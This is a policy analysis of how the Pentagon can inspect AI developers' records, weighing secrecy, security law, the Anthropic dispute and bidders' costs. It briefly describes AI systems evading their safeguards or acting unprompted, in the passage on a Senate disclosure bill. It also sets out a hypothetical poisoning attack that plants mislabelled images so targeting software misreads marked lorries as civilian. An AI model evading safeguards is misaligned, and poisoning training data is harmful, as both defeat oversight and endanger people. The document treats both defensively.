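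On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects it to do so because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

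The dispute could make developers less candid. Anthropic had told the Pentagon what it believed its model could not do safely, which is the kind of information access clauses are meant to obtain. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage open debate among the people who understand the technology best. Developers might now describe their models' weaknesses more cautiously, or only when a contract requires it.

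### A supplier's veto and a developer's knowledge

The Pentagon's central argument is that a supplier must not be able to veto military operations. Michael wrote in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that it had sought a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

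A commander should not have to telephone a company during an attack, and in a democracy the government answers for how it fights. But the evidence before Lin does not show that Anthropic had a veto over operations. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach a deployed model, and the government backed away from its own claim about backdoors. A limit that both sides know about before they sign also differs from a veto during an operation, because the military can plan around it or buy another product. The Pentagon's best example, the telephone call, concerned exceptions for uses that the contract already ruled out.

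OpenAI has more technical power over a live system than Anthropic had, since it runs the safeguards and can update them. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms anyway. Tillipman suggests that officials saw them more as agreement than constraint, because they refer to laws that the government interprets. Tillipman also asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked something that "any lawful use" permitted. The June 2026 memorandum against company control of military systems suggests the government would favour "any lawful use". A well-drafted agreement would settle this in advance. For example, it could require the company to show the Pentagon its blocking rules and test them jointly with the Pentagon before each update.

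The developers argue that they know the limits of their systems. In January 2026, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. A developer usually sees far more of a model's mistakes than any customer does, which is also a reason to open its records to the Pentagon. If Anthropic had evidence that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous attacks, the Pentagon's testers could have examined it and reached their own conclusion. The Pentagon would not have had to take the company's word, and the company would have had less reason to fear that officials were ignoring a known fault. Lin's summary of the negotiations describes three months of emails and draft contract language but mentions no request for this evidence.

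Even with access and good test results, Anthropic might have refused to drop its limits, because it also argued that doing so would contradict its founding values. Khlaaf is uneasy with both sides. In comments to The Intercept, Khlaaf said "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards, but also objected to private companies making decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility.

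### Whether a contract can fix today's law in place

A contract limit that refers to the law can weaken if the law changes. OpenAI says it has dealt with this problem because its contract refers to surveillance and autonomous weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". By its account, the Pentagon would have to keep to today's standards when using OpenAI's systems, even if the government later relaxed them.

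The parties to a contract can agree to apply the rules as they stood on a particular date. Contracts often refer to a particular edition of a technical standard, and a government can promise to do less than the law allows. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's contract does this. The only dated directive in the published wording is 3000.09 (25 January 2023), and that reference concerns testing. The limit on autonomous weapons mentions only "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date, and the clause on private information refers to "applicable" directives. The Pentagon could argue that undated references mean whatever rules are in force at the time.

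This matters because the White House has ordered an update of the directive. If the new version weakened both the testing rules and the requirement for human judgement, OpenAI would have a good argument that its models still needed the tests required in 2023, but a weaker one that the old standard of human control still applied. Other parts of the agreement may be clearer, but Tillipman notes that the public cannot assess how the freeze works without the full text.

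Even a clear freeze would last only as long as both parties wanted it to. They changed the surveillance terms within days of announcing the deal, and they could loosen others just as quickly. OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to terminate the contract, which would happen after the violation. Parties that want a more durable standard could attach its full text to the agreement, state that later changes to the standard do not apply without written consent, and commit to publishing any amendment that is not secret.

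### Regulation by contract

Tillipman's broader objection is that the United States is governing military AI through agreements that were never designed for the purpose. Unlike a statute, which applies to everyone and goes through public debate, a contract binds only those who sign it, and the public may never see it. If one company negotiates a strict limit, the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that asks for none. The government usually interprets the terms first, and any remedy for the contractor comes later. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer questions about lethal targeting and domestic surveillance.

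Reporters had to sue to see Pentagon agreements that affect how the country fights, and they still can't read the section on oversight. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed after a public backlash rather than a hearing or formal review. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon described their purpose as "lawful operational use", from which outsiders can't learn anything about testing or access. Several of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so a model's design records may belong to a developer further down the supply chain.

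A defender of contracts could reply that Congress is slow, that AI changes quickly, and that existing law binds the military whatever a contract contains. The government can also make contracts consistent when it wants to. On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a standard clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of the vendor's policies. Cloud Publica reports that the draft would also give the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful government purpose" and override conflicting vendor terms. The agency extended the public comment period after companies objected.

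The draft clause and Hegseth's instruction show that the government can impose a single term on every AI vendor, which it has chosen to do to secure freedom of use. It could also require every vendor to provide access to design evidence as a condition of award, and the Pentagon's own complaint about black boxes would be a good reason to do so.

Tillipman's argument is more persuasive for limits on use than for access. A company and a procurement official should not be the ones to decide whether software may choose whom to attack, because that decision matters to people outside the contract. A buyer's right to inspect what it pays for is a normal subject for a contract, though a statute could set a minimum that a hurried official cannot bargain away. The AI bill of materials in the Senate committee's bill would set part of that minimum.

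## Protecting secrets while giving access

Inspecting a developer's records puts two sets of secrets at risk. In the drone case, the start-up wants to protect its model weights, labelled images and training methods from rivals. The ministry wants to protect where the drones will fly, what they will look for and how its testers try to fool them, because an enemy could use that knowledge to hide its vehicles. Both have good reasons for secrecy, but it can leave nobody able to explain a fault.

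### How secrecy obstructs inspection

In the United States, a company needs a facility clearance before it can perform a contract that requires access to classified information, according to form instructions published by AcqNotes (2014). Its engineers also need personal clearances. The start-up won an unclassified reconnaissance contract, so it may have neither.

Suppose the ministry plans to attack supply lorries at dusk in a particular valley. An engineer at the start-up could warn the ministry that the training set contains only 300 vehicles at dusk, but the ministry can't describe the mission to someone without a clearance. It could ask about 20 combinations of light and terrain at once, to hide which one it cares about. This works for simple counts but is much less useful for diagnosing a strange error, because the engineer would need to see the image that caused it.

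A security clearance may not be enough to allow access. US export law can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign employee as an export, and National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that this can apply even to employees with the right clearances. Training material from DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, shows that some sensitive unclassified information is marked to keep it from foreigners or from all contractors. A rule proposed in May 2026 would also extend checks on contractors' foreign ownership beyond classified contracts, although Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that most commercial purchases would be exempt.

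Officials can make this worse by classifying too much, because unnecessary secrets reduce the number of engineers who can help. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October memo in which the Pentagon blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered its mission.

A developer may not know how its system is used after it enters service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know whether Claude was used in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He nonetheless told Bloomberg that the use case did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. That may be a fair reading of the policies, but a company can't check whether its model's answer was wrong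 without seeing what users asked.

Officials also face obstacles to access. A top-secret clearance does not entitle anyone to look inside the start-up's model if the licence only covers running it. If the training images are in a commercial cloud, a tester on an isolated classified network cannot reach them. The start-up can send a copy to that network, but may never get it back.

The cleared staff whom OpenAI places with the government can discuss the mission and the model together. But they can't share classified details with uncleared colleagues, and those colleagues may be the only people who remember why the company dropped a test.

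### Legal protection for a developer's records

Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, so a developer may fear that a rival will ask for whatever it gives the Pentagon. For OTs, section 4021 of title 10, as printed in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, removes much of that risk for five years. During that time, the Act cannot compel the Pentagon to release a proposal and its supporting documents, or a business plan or technical information submitted in confidence. If the start-up included its list of image sources in a bid in January 2027, the exemption would last until January 2032. The exemption should also cover prototype OTs, which are made under the same authority.

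The exemption applies to material submitted in a process that could lead to an award, so it may not cover test logs that an inspector copies two years into the work. For those, the start-up would rely on the Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which has no fixed time limit and also covers ordinary contracts. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such secrets without legal authority. That law generally does not apply to outside experts hired by the ministry, so the sample access clause requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

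These laws restrict what the government may publish. They do not entitle a developer to withhold records that its contract requires it to show, and they cannot stop a spy from stealing the government's copy.

### Inspecting without taking a copy

A ministry can learn a good deal without keeping the developer's files. There are six main arrangements, and each has different blind spots.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | What it hides | Who may be shut out | How it could fail |
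|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing at the developer's premises | Files and engineers' answers | Records kept elsewhere | Uncleared engineers, if questions concern the mission | The company removes awkward files first |
| Secure review room | How the model handles secret test scenarios | Anything the developer did not bring | Uncleared and some foreign staff | The developer brings a different version |
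| Escrow | Nothing until release, then the deposited files | Whatever the developer left out | The ministry, until an agreed event | The deposit is outdated or will not run |
| Remote testing | The model's behaviour | Training data and known faults | Testers whose images are classified | The developer recognises the tests or swaps the model |
| Cleared third-party assessor | Both sides' secrets, but only to the assessor | Most details, from the ministry | Assessors without clearances | The assessor wants more work from the developer |
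| Summary with a right to verify | What the developer reports | Raw records, unless inspectors ask | Hardly anyone, until inspectors verify it | Nobody uses the right |

When inspectors view records at the start-up's premises, the main worry is that someone has edited them. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can reveal this because changing even one label in the file produces a different code. When the contract is awarded, the start-up would give the ministry the hash of each dataset and test log but keep the files. Years later, inspectors could recalculate the hashes, and any mismatch would show that a file had changed. Hashes cannot reveal that the start-up left out a test log from the beginning.

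Under escrow, a neutral custodian keeps the weights, training images and instructions for rebuilding the model. The contract lists the events that trigger their release, such as bankruptcy, a refusal to cooperate after a serious error or the withdrawal of an old version. An untested deposit is of little use, so the custodian should rebuild the model once a year and compare its outputs with those of the version in service. To make theft harder, the start-up could encrypt the deposit and split the key so that the custodian and the ministry each hold half.

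In remote testing, the model stays on the start-up's servers, and the ministry sends images and receives labels with confidence scores. Testers can check that the start-up has not replaced the model by resending some old images and seeing whether the scores are identical. But a customer that collects enough labels can use them to train an imitation of the model, so the start-up will want to limit the number of images. At 10,000 a month, sending the 360,000 images needed to cover every combination of conditions would take three years.

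Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI's cloud arrangement allows "independent verification", but this helps OpenAI check how the Pentagon uses the model more than it helps the Pentagon check how OpenAI built it.

A security-cleared assessor could study the start-up's records and the ministry's plans, and then tell the ministry only that the software had too little training data for the mission. The ministry would have to trust that judgement without seeing most of the evidence. It should therefore choose and pay the assessor itself, and bar the assessor from selling other services to the start-up for a few years.

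Summaries are the cheapest option and the easiest to abuse. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the OMB memorandum on language models for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. OMB acknowledges that vendors seldom produce all three summary cards, which cover the model, the system and the data. A right to verify vendors' claims would answer much of Hickok's criticism, but only if someone used it.

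### A spot check and a secure room for the drone software

While the drone carries only a camera, a summary with a right to verify is probably enough. Suppose the start-up reports 200 test results and has made ten of them look better than they were. Inspectors choose results at random and compare them with the raw logs at the company's office. Checking 20 results gives them about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one false one, and checking 50 raises the chance to about 95 per cent. The start-up doesn't know which results the inspectors will choose, so it has a reason to report all of them honestly.

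This method cannot find a test that is missing from the list. Inspectors would have to look for missing tests in other records, for example by picking dates when the company paid for a lot of computing time and asking what it was running.

Once the ministry decides to arm the drone, its testers need to use secret footage, and a secure room becomes worth the trouble. The process might go like this:

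1. A cleared engineer from the start-up brings the current model on an encrypted drive. The ministry checks its hash against that of the version in service.
2. Testers load the model onto a computer with no network connection and run 2,000 classified images through it.
3. The model mislabels 18 per cent of the buses at dusk. The engineer looks at the images and notices that most of the mislabelled buses have luggage on the roof.
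4. A security officer approves an unclassified sentence for the engineer to take home: "Collect more images of buses with roof luggage in poor light."
5. Both sides watch as the ministry destroys the drive and wipes the computer. The ministry keeps the test results.

The start-up learns how to fix the fault without learning where the ministry plans to fight, and the ministry doesn't keep the weights. If the start-up has no cleared engineer, the testers can still measure the error but may not notice the luggage. The ministry should therefore arrange clearances for two engineers when it awards the contract.

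If the start-up retrains the model on the secret footage itself, it may face limits on how it can use the result. The National Law Review article warns that if a company trains a model on controlled unclassified information (sensitive government information that is not classified), the model's outputs may need the same protection. Classified footage would create a greater problem, since the start-up might be unable to sell the retrained model or let most of its engineers work on it. The start-up would need a separate copy of the model for the ministry.

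### The fiscal 2026 act's security and assessment rules

The US defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals with both protecting AI and assessing it. Section 1513, the part most relevant to contracts, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then to amend DFARS, or take "other similar action", so that contractors follow it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers weights, source code, training data, development methods and evaluation software. An inspector would ask about the same items, but the section is meant to protect them from theft and sabotage and does not give the Pentagon a right to examine them.

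The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Officials must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section applies to companies with "a contract or other agreement", which would include an OT, although a change to DFARS alone would not automatically apply to OTs. The section requires a progress update to Congress in June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework or the new clause.

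Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking how contractors protect sensitive information. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) presents the section as a possible equivalent for AI. CMMC's own future is now uncertain, because on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase, which would have introduced certification by outside assessors from 10 November. The Pentagon also put all later stages on hold, according to the law firm McDermott. A revised DFARS text from Tenaglia (2026) reflects the suspension. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still studying companies' comments in September.

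There is therefore little sign that section 1513 has produced a binding contract clause. CMMC, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act, took years to introduce. A separate proposal of June 2026 would require civilian agencies' contractors to also follow rules on protecting controlled information and reporting incidents, according to Mayer Brown (2026), but those rules are not specific to AI.

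Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own practices. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it calls for standards on auditing AI systems and a department-wide policy against threats such as tampering, data leaks and copying a model through repeated queries. The policy was due in June 2026, and a report to Congress was due on 31 August. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, published three weeks before the report was due, describes the administration's aim as moving faster with less bureaucracy while keeping a real security requirement. The policy would bind a contractor only through a term in its agreement.

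Section 1533 could do more for oversight of design. By June 2027, a Pentagon team must complete a standard framework for assessing AI models, including requirements for documenting how developers made them. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) defines major systems to exclude those with fewer than 500 Pentagon users a year and research or test systems not yet in operational use. If 40 analysts used the drone software, it would not count as major, even if the Pentagon later put it on a weapon. A contracting officer could still use the framework's documentation requirements for smaller purchases.

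The act also creates a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments and training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A sandbox approved for classified work could serve as the secure room in the drone case, although Congress did not design sandboxes for inspecting developers' models.

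### Whether more access means less security

Developers often object that every inspection makes a leak more likely. This is true of inspections that create extra copies of a model's weights. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one place that stores them. Over five years, the risk of theft is about 10 per cent with one copy and about 33 per cent with four copies in equally secure places, if the risks are independent. A ministry that demands the weights and then shares them with a test centre and two contractors therefore makes theft considerably more likely.

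Inspectors can read a list of image sources without copying the model's weights, and what they find may improve security. Suppose an enemy adds 400 pictures of military lorries with a yellow stripe to a free image collection and labels them all as civilian. A start-up trains its software on the collection, and the software learns to treat a yellow stripe as the mark of a civilian vehicle. Ordinary tests contain no striped lorries, so the software passes. An inspector who saw that 400 images came from one unknown contributor would have a reason to look at them.

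Some security rules also depend on access. Section 1532 of the same act generally prohibits the Pentagon from acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The National Law Review article advises contractors to trace the ownership of every AI tool they use, including free base models. The Pentagon can hardly check an AI tool's origins if its developers will not reveal what they built it on.

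*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that treats disclosure as a security measure. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and a serious vulnerability within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill would not cover the start-up, which is too small.

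The reports would be valuable to a spy, since they would list the people with access and the known weaknesses. The Pentagon would have to guard them about as carefully as the weights. Holding the reports would still be much less risky than holding the models, and without them officials might keep using a model after someone had stolen it or tampered with it.

A ministry should therefore have to justify each copy it wants to keep, but it should not need a special reason to look.

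### What legislators and the public can see

Outsiders may learn almost nothing about the military's AI even when inspectors have full access. Toh and Ayoub write that Congress and the public often lack basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they are safe. The military's AI inventories are secret, and agencies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. Unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

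A contractor's poor record can also stay hidden from the public. Officials write reports rating contractors' performance and consult them before awarding new contracts, but Trope notes that the public cannot get these reports through freedom-of-information requests. If the start-up had repeatedly delivered its test logs late, the next contracting officer would know, but a journalist probably would not.

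Some of this secrecy is justified. If the ministry announced that its software mislabels a fifth of civilian vehicles at dusk, an enemy would know when the drones were least reliable. Other secrets only protect officials. DCSA's training material forbids marking material as controlled unclassified information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative errors, or to prevent embarrassment. But outsiders can't see the marked pages, so they can't tell whether officials obey that rule. Someone with access has to check, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee's staff with security clearances.

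The five-year exemption for OT material only blocks requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so Congress can still ask for the material. A committee could receive the error rates and failed tests in a closed session. When the contract is awarded, the ministry and the start-up could agree to publish a short statement each year on whether government testers had run their own tests, whether inspectors had used their right to see the records, and whether the software had undergone a weapons review. None of this would reveal a target or a training method, but mentioning a weapons review would disclose that the ministry was considering a weapon, so in some cases only the committee should receive that information.

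## The effect of access demands on speed and on who bids

Every access term places some burden on the developer. In the drone case, the start-up would have to keep records, answer inspectors' questions and risk exposing its methods, and few of its civilian customers would ask for any of that. If the ministry demands too much, the start-up can sell to traffic authorities instead. Companies often warn that oversight slows projects and drives innovative firms away from defence, but hardly anyone has measured these effects. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a US Air Force lawyer.

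### What AI companies told Bowne

Bowne searched business databases for American companies whose AI, such as computer vision or robotics, could have a military use, and invited 370 to take part. Executives and managers at 111 companies completed the online survey. About 84 per cent would count as small businesses in a Pentagon competition. Forty-nine were early-stage start-ups, 51 had raised later rounds of investment, and 11 were publicly traded. Most were nontraditional contractors, and about 23 per cent had never carried out a Pentagon contract. Bowne then interviewed people from 15 of the companies, which ranged from start-ups with fewer than ten employees to some of the world's largest technology firms.

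Of the companies, 91 per cent agreed that the Pentagon was an attractive customer, but 88 per cent said that competing for its contracts took more time and effort than competing for commercial ones. When Bowne asked what discouraged them from working with it, 68 per cent chose the length of the purchasing process and 60 per cent its complexity. Fewer chose intellectual property (35 per cent) or ethical concerns (8 per cent).

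The order changed when Bowne asked which terms would prevent a company from working with the Pentagon. A hundred companies answered, and each could choose several terms. The table lists the main answers and compares each term with an access clause.

| Term | Companies it would stop | Would an access clause involve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights in data or software | 55% | Not usually |
| More than six months from proposal to funding | 54% | Only if talks about access delay the award |
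| Security clearances | 36% | Sometimes, if testers use secret material |
| Government purpose rights | 28% | Not usually |
| Non-negotiable clauses | 26% | Yes, if access is a pass-or-fail requirement |
| Cost accounting standards | 20% | No |
| Auditing | 9% | This is the closest match |
| Possible use on a weapon | 9% | No, though it matters in the drone case |

The share of AI companies that would refuse an inspection may be higher than Bowne's 9 per cent. Bowne listed auditing next to cost accounting standards, so many respondents probably thought of accountants checking invoices rather than engineers reading about failed tests. Bowne did not ask about access to training data or test logs. The 26 per cent who objected to non-negotiable clauses are a clearer warning that access demands could deter bidders, since a pass-or-fail access clause is non-negotiable.

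All 15 interviewees raised intellectual property, and several said that giving away certain rights could threaten their company's existence. An executive at a traditional defence contractor described two recent solicitations in which companies were told not to bid unless they would grant unlimited or government purpose rights on the first day. "Easy, that's a no bid", the executive said, but added that the company might reconsider if the Pentagon explained exactly which rights it wanted and when.

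Interviewees were more flexible about training data. According to Bowne, they generally accepted that the Pentagon might need access to it to check for bias, and this need could make them less opposed to granting data rights. They wanted fair payment and protection against release to third parties, and a few also welcomed escrow. These answers support keeping requests to inspect records separate from demands for rights. Congress may be moving the other way on rights. In July, Field (2026) reported in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both chambers' defence bills would make government purpose rights the default under new right-to-repair rules. If the companies' answers still hold, that default could deter more of them than an access clause would.

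The evidence on contract type is weaker. An earlier article by Bowne, *Making the Pentagon an Even More Attractive Customer for AI Upstarts*, reports that 74 per cent of companies with a preference favoured OTs over FAR contracts. But 47 per cent had no preference, mostly because they had little or no Pentagon experience, and the thesis omits the question from its analysis as potentially unreliable. The interviews are more informative because every interviewee who had supplied AI under both kinds of agreement preferred OTs. They valued the speed and the freedom to negotiate, although several said officials had put standard defence clauses into their OTs anyway.

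### How far the answers can be trusted

A company risks nothing by telling a researcher that it would refuse a term, but it may accept the term when a $20 million award depends on it. It may also exaggerate its objections in the hope that officials will soften their terms. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Twenty companies told Bowne that cost accounting standards would stop them from working with the Pentagon, but only 15 disagreed that they were willing and able to comply with those standards.

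Selection bias is a bigger problem. Bowne could not draw a random sample because nobody has a full list of AI companies with relevant products, and warns against applying the results to the whole industry. Seven in ten invited companies did not complete the survey. Those that had already given up on defence had little reason to do so, so the results may understate how many companies the Pentagon deters. Respondents also knew that Bowne worked for the Pentagon, which may have made them more polite about it.

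The survey is also old, and some companies might now answer differently. Bowne published its first results in February 2021, before ChatGPT existed and five years before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. About 65 per cent of respondents were comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes (the earlier article says 75 per cent), and interviewees often described the Pentagon as more trustworthy than commercial customers.

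The market has also changed. *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes defence technology as a former taboo that has become a favourite of venture capitalists, with the wars in Ukraine and Iran increasing demand. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes both record investment and growing unease. More money could help companies cover the cost of oversight, but it could also attract investors who expect quick sales. No newer survey of this larger market seems to include Bowne's questions.

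Cases in which companies refused defence work or withheld data provide little evidence of how access demands affect bidding. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on use, and Google's stated reason for leaving the drone-swarm contest was a lack of resources. The C-17's suppliers did withhold data, but the Air Force wanted it for maintenance, long after the purchase. In the Defense Innovation Unit's trial, the vendor that feared exposing its algorithm cooperated once the unit promised confidentiality. One of Bowne's respondents lost 12 job candidates when they learned that the company had a Pentagon research award, and different access terms would not have prevented that.

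A ministry could collect better evidence cheaply by asking every company that opened a solicitation but did not bid to give its main reason, then comparing the answers for solicitations with and without an access clause. The comparison would be imperfect because the purchases would also differ in other ways, but it would record what companies did when offered real contracts.

### The case for buying quickly

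Ukraine has the strongest reason to put speed first. Goussac and Boulanin explain that it turned to cheap drones because it was short of tanks and artillery, and then to AI because Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. An advantage from new software can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. If a product would be useful for six months, a three-month review takes up half of that time.

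Ukraine responded by letting the people who use the equipment choose it. Brave1, which started in April 2023, runs the marketplace where units buy directly. It also brings together military users, companies and investors, which gives companies the contact with users that Bowne's respondents wanted. About 94 per cent of those respondents considered it very or extremely important to work with users during a contract, and one chief executive complained of being able to meet Pentagon users only once a month.

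Other countries can copy Ukraine's marketplace more easily than its wartime circumstances. A Ukrainian unit that loses a few cheap drones to a software fault can buy a different model the next week. An army that installs one targeting system in every brigade can't replace it so easily, and a country at peace has time to examine the records. Ukraine has chosen to keep rules light, and its digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulating AI in defence.

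The Pentagon tried to match Ukraine's pace with Replicator, which it announced in August 2023. The programme was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Officials used an open call for commercial products and agreements outside the FAR to shorten a process that usually takes several years. They said Replicator would follow Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles, but Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how officials could apply these on that timetable.

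Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025. Goussac and Boulanin's study, published six months later, gives the target but not the number delivered. Without that number, Replicator is not evidence that lighter procedures helped the Pentagon meet a short deadline.

The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 goes further by making procedures easier to waive. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, the memorandum treats testing, contracting processes and security approvals for software as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. Some complaints about these procedures are justified. One of Bowne's interviewees found the security approval for Pentagon networks slow and costly, and others had waited years for a decision on a bid.

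A waiver of the Pentagon's own procedures would not by itself release the start-up from an access clause it had signed. But officials could use the waiver to skip the tests they needed the records for, and the clause would then have little practical effect.

### How lighter scrutiny can cost more later

*Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the memorandum turns oversight from a starting point into something officials can bargain away. The commentary's most practical argument is that deciding which checks a project can safely skip takes experience, and the Pentagon is losing experienced purchasing officials through retirements, buyouts and job cuts. The remaining contracting officers must also judge a model's "objectivity", which the memorandum makes a main purchasing criterion without explaining how to assess it.

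This does not prove that any particular waiver was unwise, and a smaller workforce could also be an argument for fewer procedures. If an office can properly review ten projects a year and has 40, requiring a full review of each creates a queue. But a waiver board faces the same staff shortage, because someone has to tell it what would go wrong without the check.

In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Toh and Gledhill (2025) argue that Congress has made a similar mistake with prices. Since 1962, contractors on many large contracts have had to certify that their cost and pricing data are accurate, complete and current. The contract value above which this rule applies had risen from $100,000 to $2 million by October 2025, and bills in both chambers would have raised it to $10 million. Between January 2017 and June 2019, the parts supplier TransDigm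 arranged for 95 per cent of its military contracts to fall below the threshold, and the Pentagon's inspector general found $20.8 million in excess profits.

AI companies are often exempt from the requirement because their products count as commercial. Palantir's licences for the Maven Smart System count as commercial, even though the military needed the system to handle classified information. Officials normally check a commercial price against the prices of similar products, which is difficult when only a few companies sell the most advanced models.

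Toh and Gledhill also dispute that disclosure is what slows purchasing. They cite a 2022 GAO study showing that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts do not require certified price data, so the requirement can hardly explain delays across the system. They write that contractors sometimes cause the delay by withholding the data.

Microsoft's augmented-reality headset for the Army is an example of weak testing. Four years after the 2018 award, the inspector general found that officials still had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance for the headset, and warned that the Army could waste the agreement's full value on something soldiers might not want. Most soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment. By October 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion without choosing an effective prototype. Clear standards at the start would not have guaranteed success, but they would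 probably have exposed the headset's problems sooner.

Price data and user trials are different from records of how a developer trained a model, so these cases support access clauses only by analogy, but they still help to show what a ministry has to weigh. Suppose that checking the start-up's records would delay the drone by two months, and that a serious fault discovered after delivery would ground it for eight. If the check would catch any such fault in time for a quick repair, it saves time on average only when the chance of a fault is above 25 per cent. If the check took two weeks, the figure would fall to about 6 per cent, so a quicker check is worthwhile even when faults are much less likely. This calculation counts only time. A faulty drone might also kill people, which is a reason to accept some delay even when the chance of a fault is below these figures.

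### Separating the cost of access from other delays

An access clause creates three main burdens. Engineers spend time compiling records and answering questions, lawyers negotiate the wording, and the developer runs some risk that its methods will leak. Most of the delays companies complain about have causes unrelated to access demands. Bowne's interviewees mentioned budgets, protests by losing bidders, accounting rules, unclear requests and long silences from officials.

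Security clearances are a partial exception, because a developer may need them before its engineers can discuss a secret mission with inspectors. But companies also need clearances for much other defence work, and the Pentagon can speed them up without reducing oversight. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, September 2026) describes a Defense Innovation Unit plan to do this for start-ups.

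Congress suspects that some delays come from habit. Field writes that lawmakers worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers it already has. Waivers have evidently not satisfied defence technology executives either. Osmonbekov reports that in November 2026, ten months after the memorandum, executives were still telling a *Fortune* audience that the Pentagon had an "Industrial Age" bureaucracy.

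The effect of an access clause also depends on when the parties discuss it. Suppose the start-up expects its first payment five months after it bids. If lawyers then spend six weeks arguing about access, the wait grows to more than six months, which 54 per cent of Bowne's respondents would not accept. The start-up might run out of cash and have to withdraw, even if it would have agreed to everything in the clause. If the ministry had published the wording with the solicitation, the parties could have had the same discussion while evaluators were reading the bids.

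### Making access cheaper

Published expectations help most when they include the actual contract wording. A start-up's lawyer could then review the clause once and recognise it in every later solicitation. The wording should also be plain. About 71 per cent of Bowne's respondents disagreed that the Pentagon's terms were easy to understand, and some start-ups had hired expensive specialists to interpret the data rights clauses.

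A standard evidence package would save more time. Suppose the start-up needs 200 hours to assemble its image sources, test results and list of known faults. If five buyers each want these in a different form, the work takes 1,000 hours. If all five accept the same package and each later bid needs only 20 hours of updates, it takes 280. The package would have to state which version of the software it describes, because a buyer relying on an outdated package might miss a new fault.

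Paying for access can also make it more attractive to bidders. The ministry could buy the access package for a fixed price as soon as it selects the start-up, before the main contract is ready. A small company would then get some money while it waits for the contract, when it is most vulnerable, and inspectors could start reading earlier.

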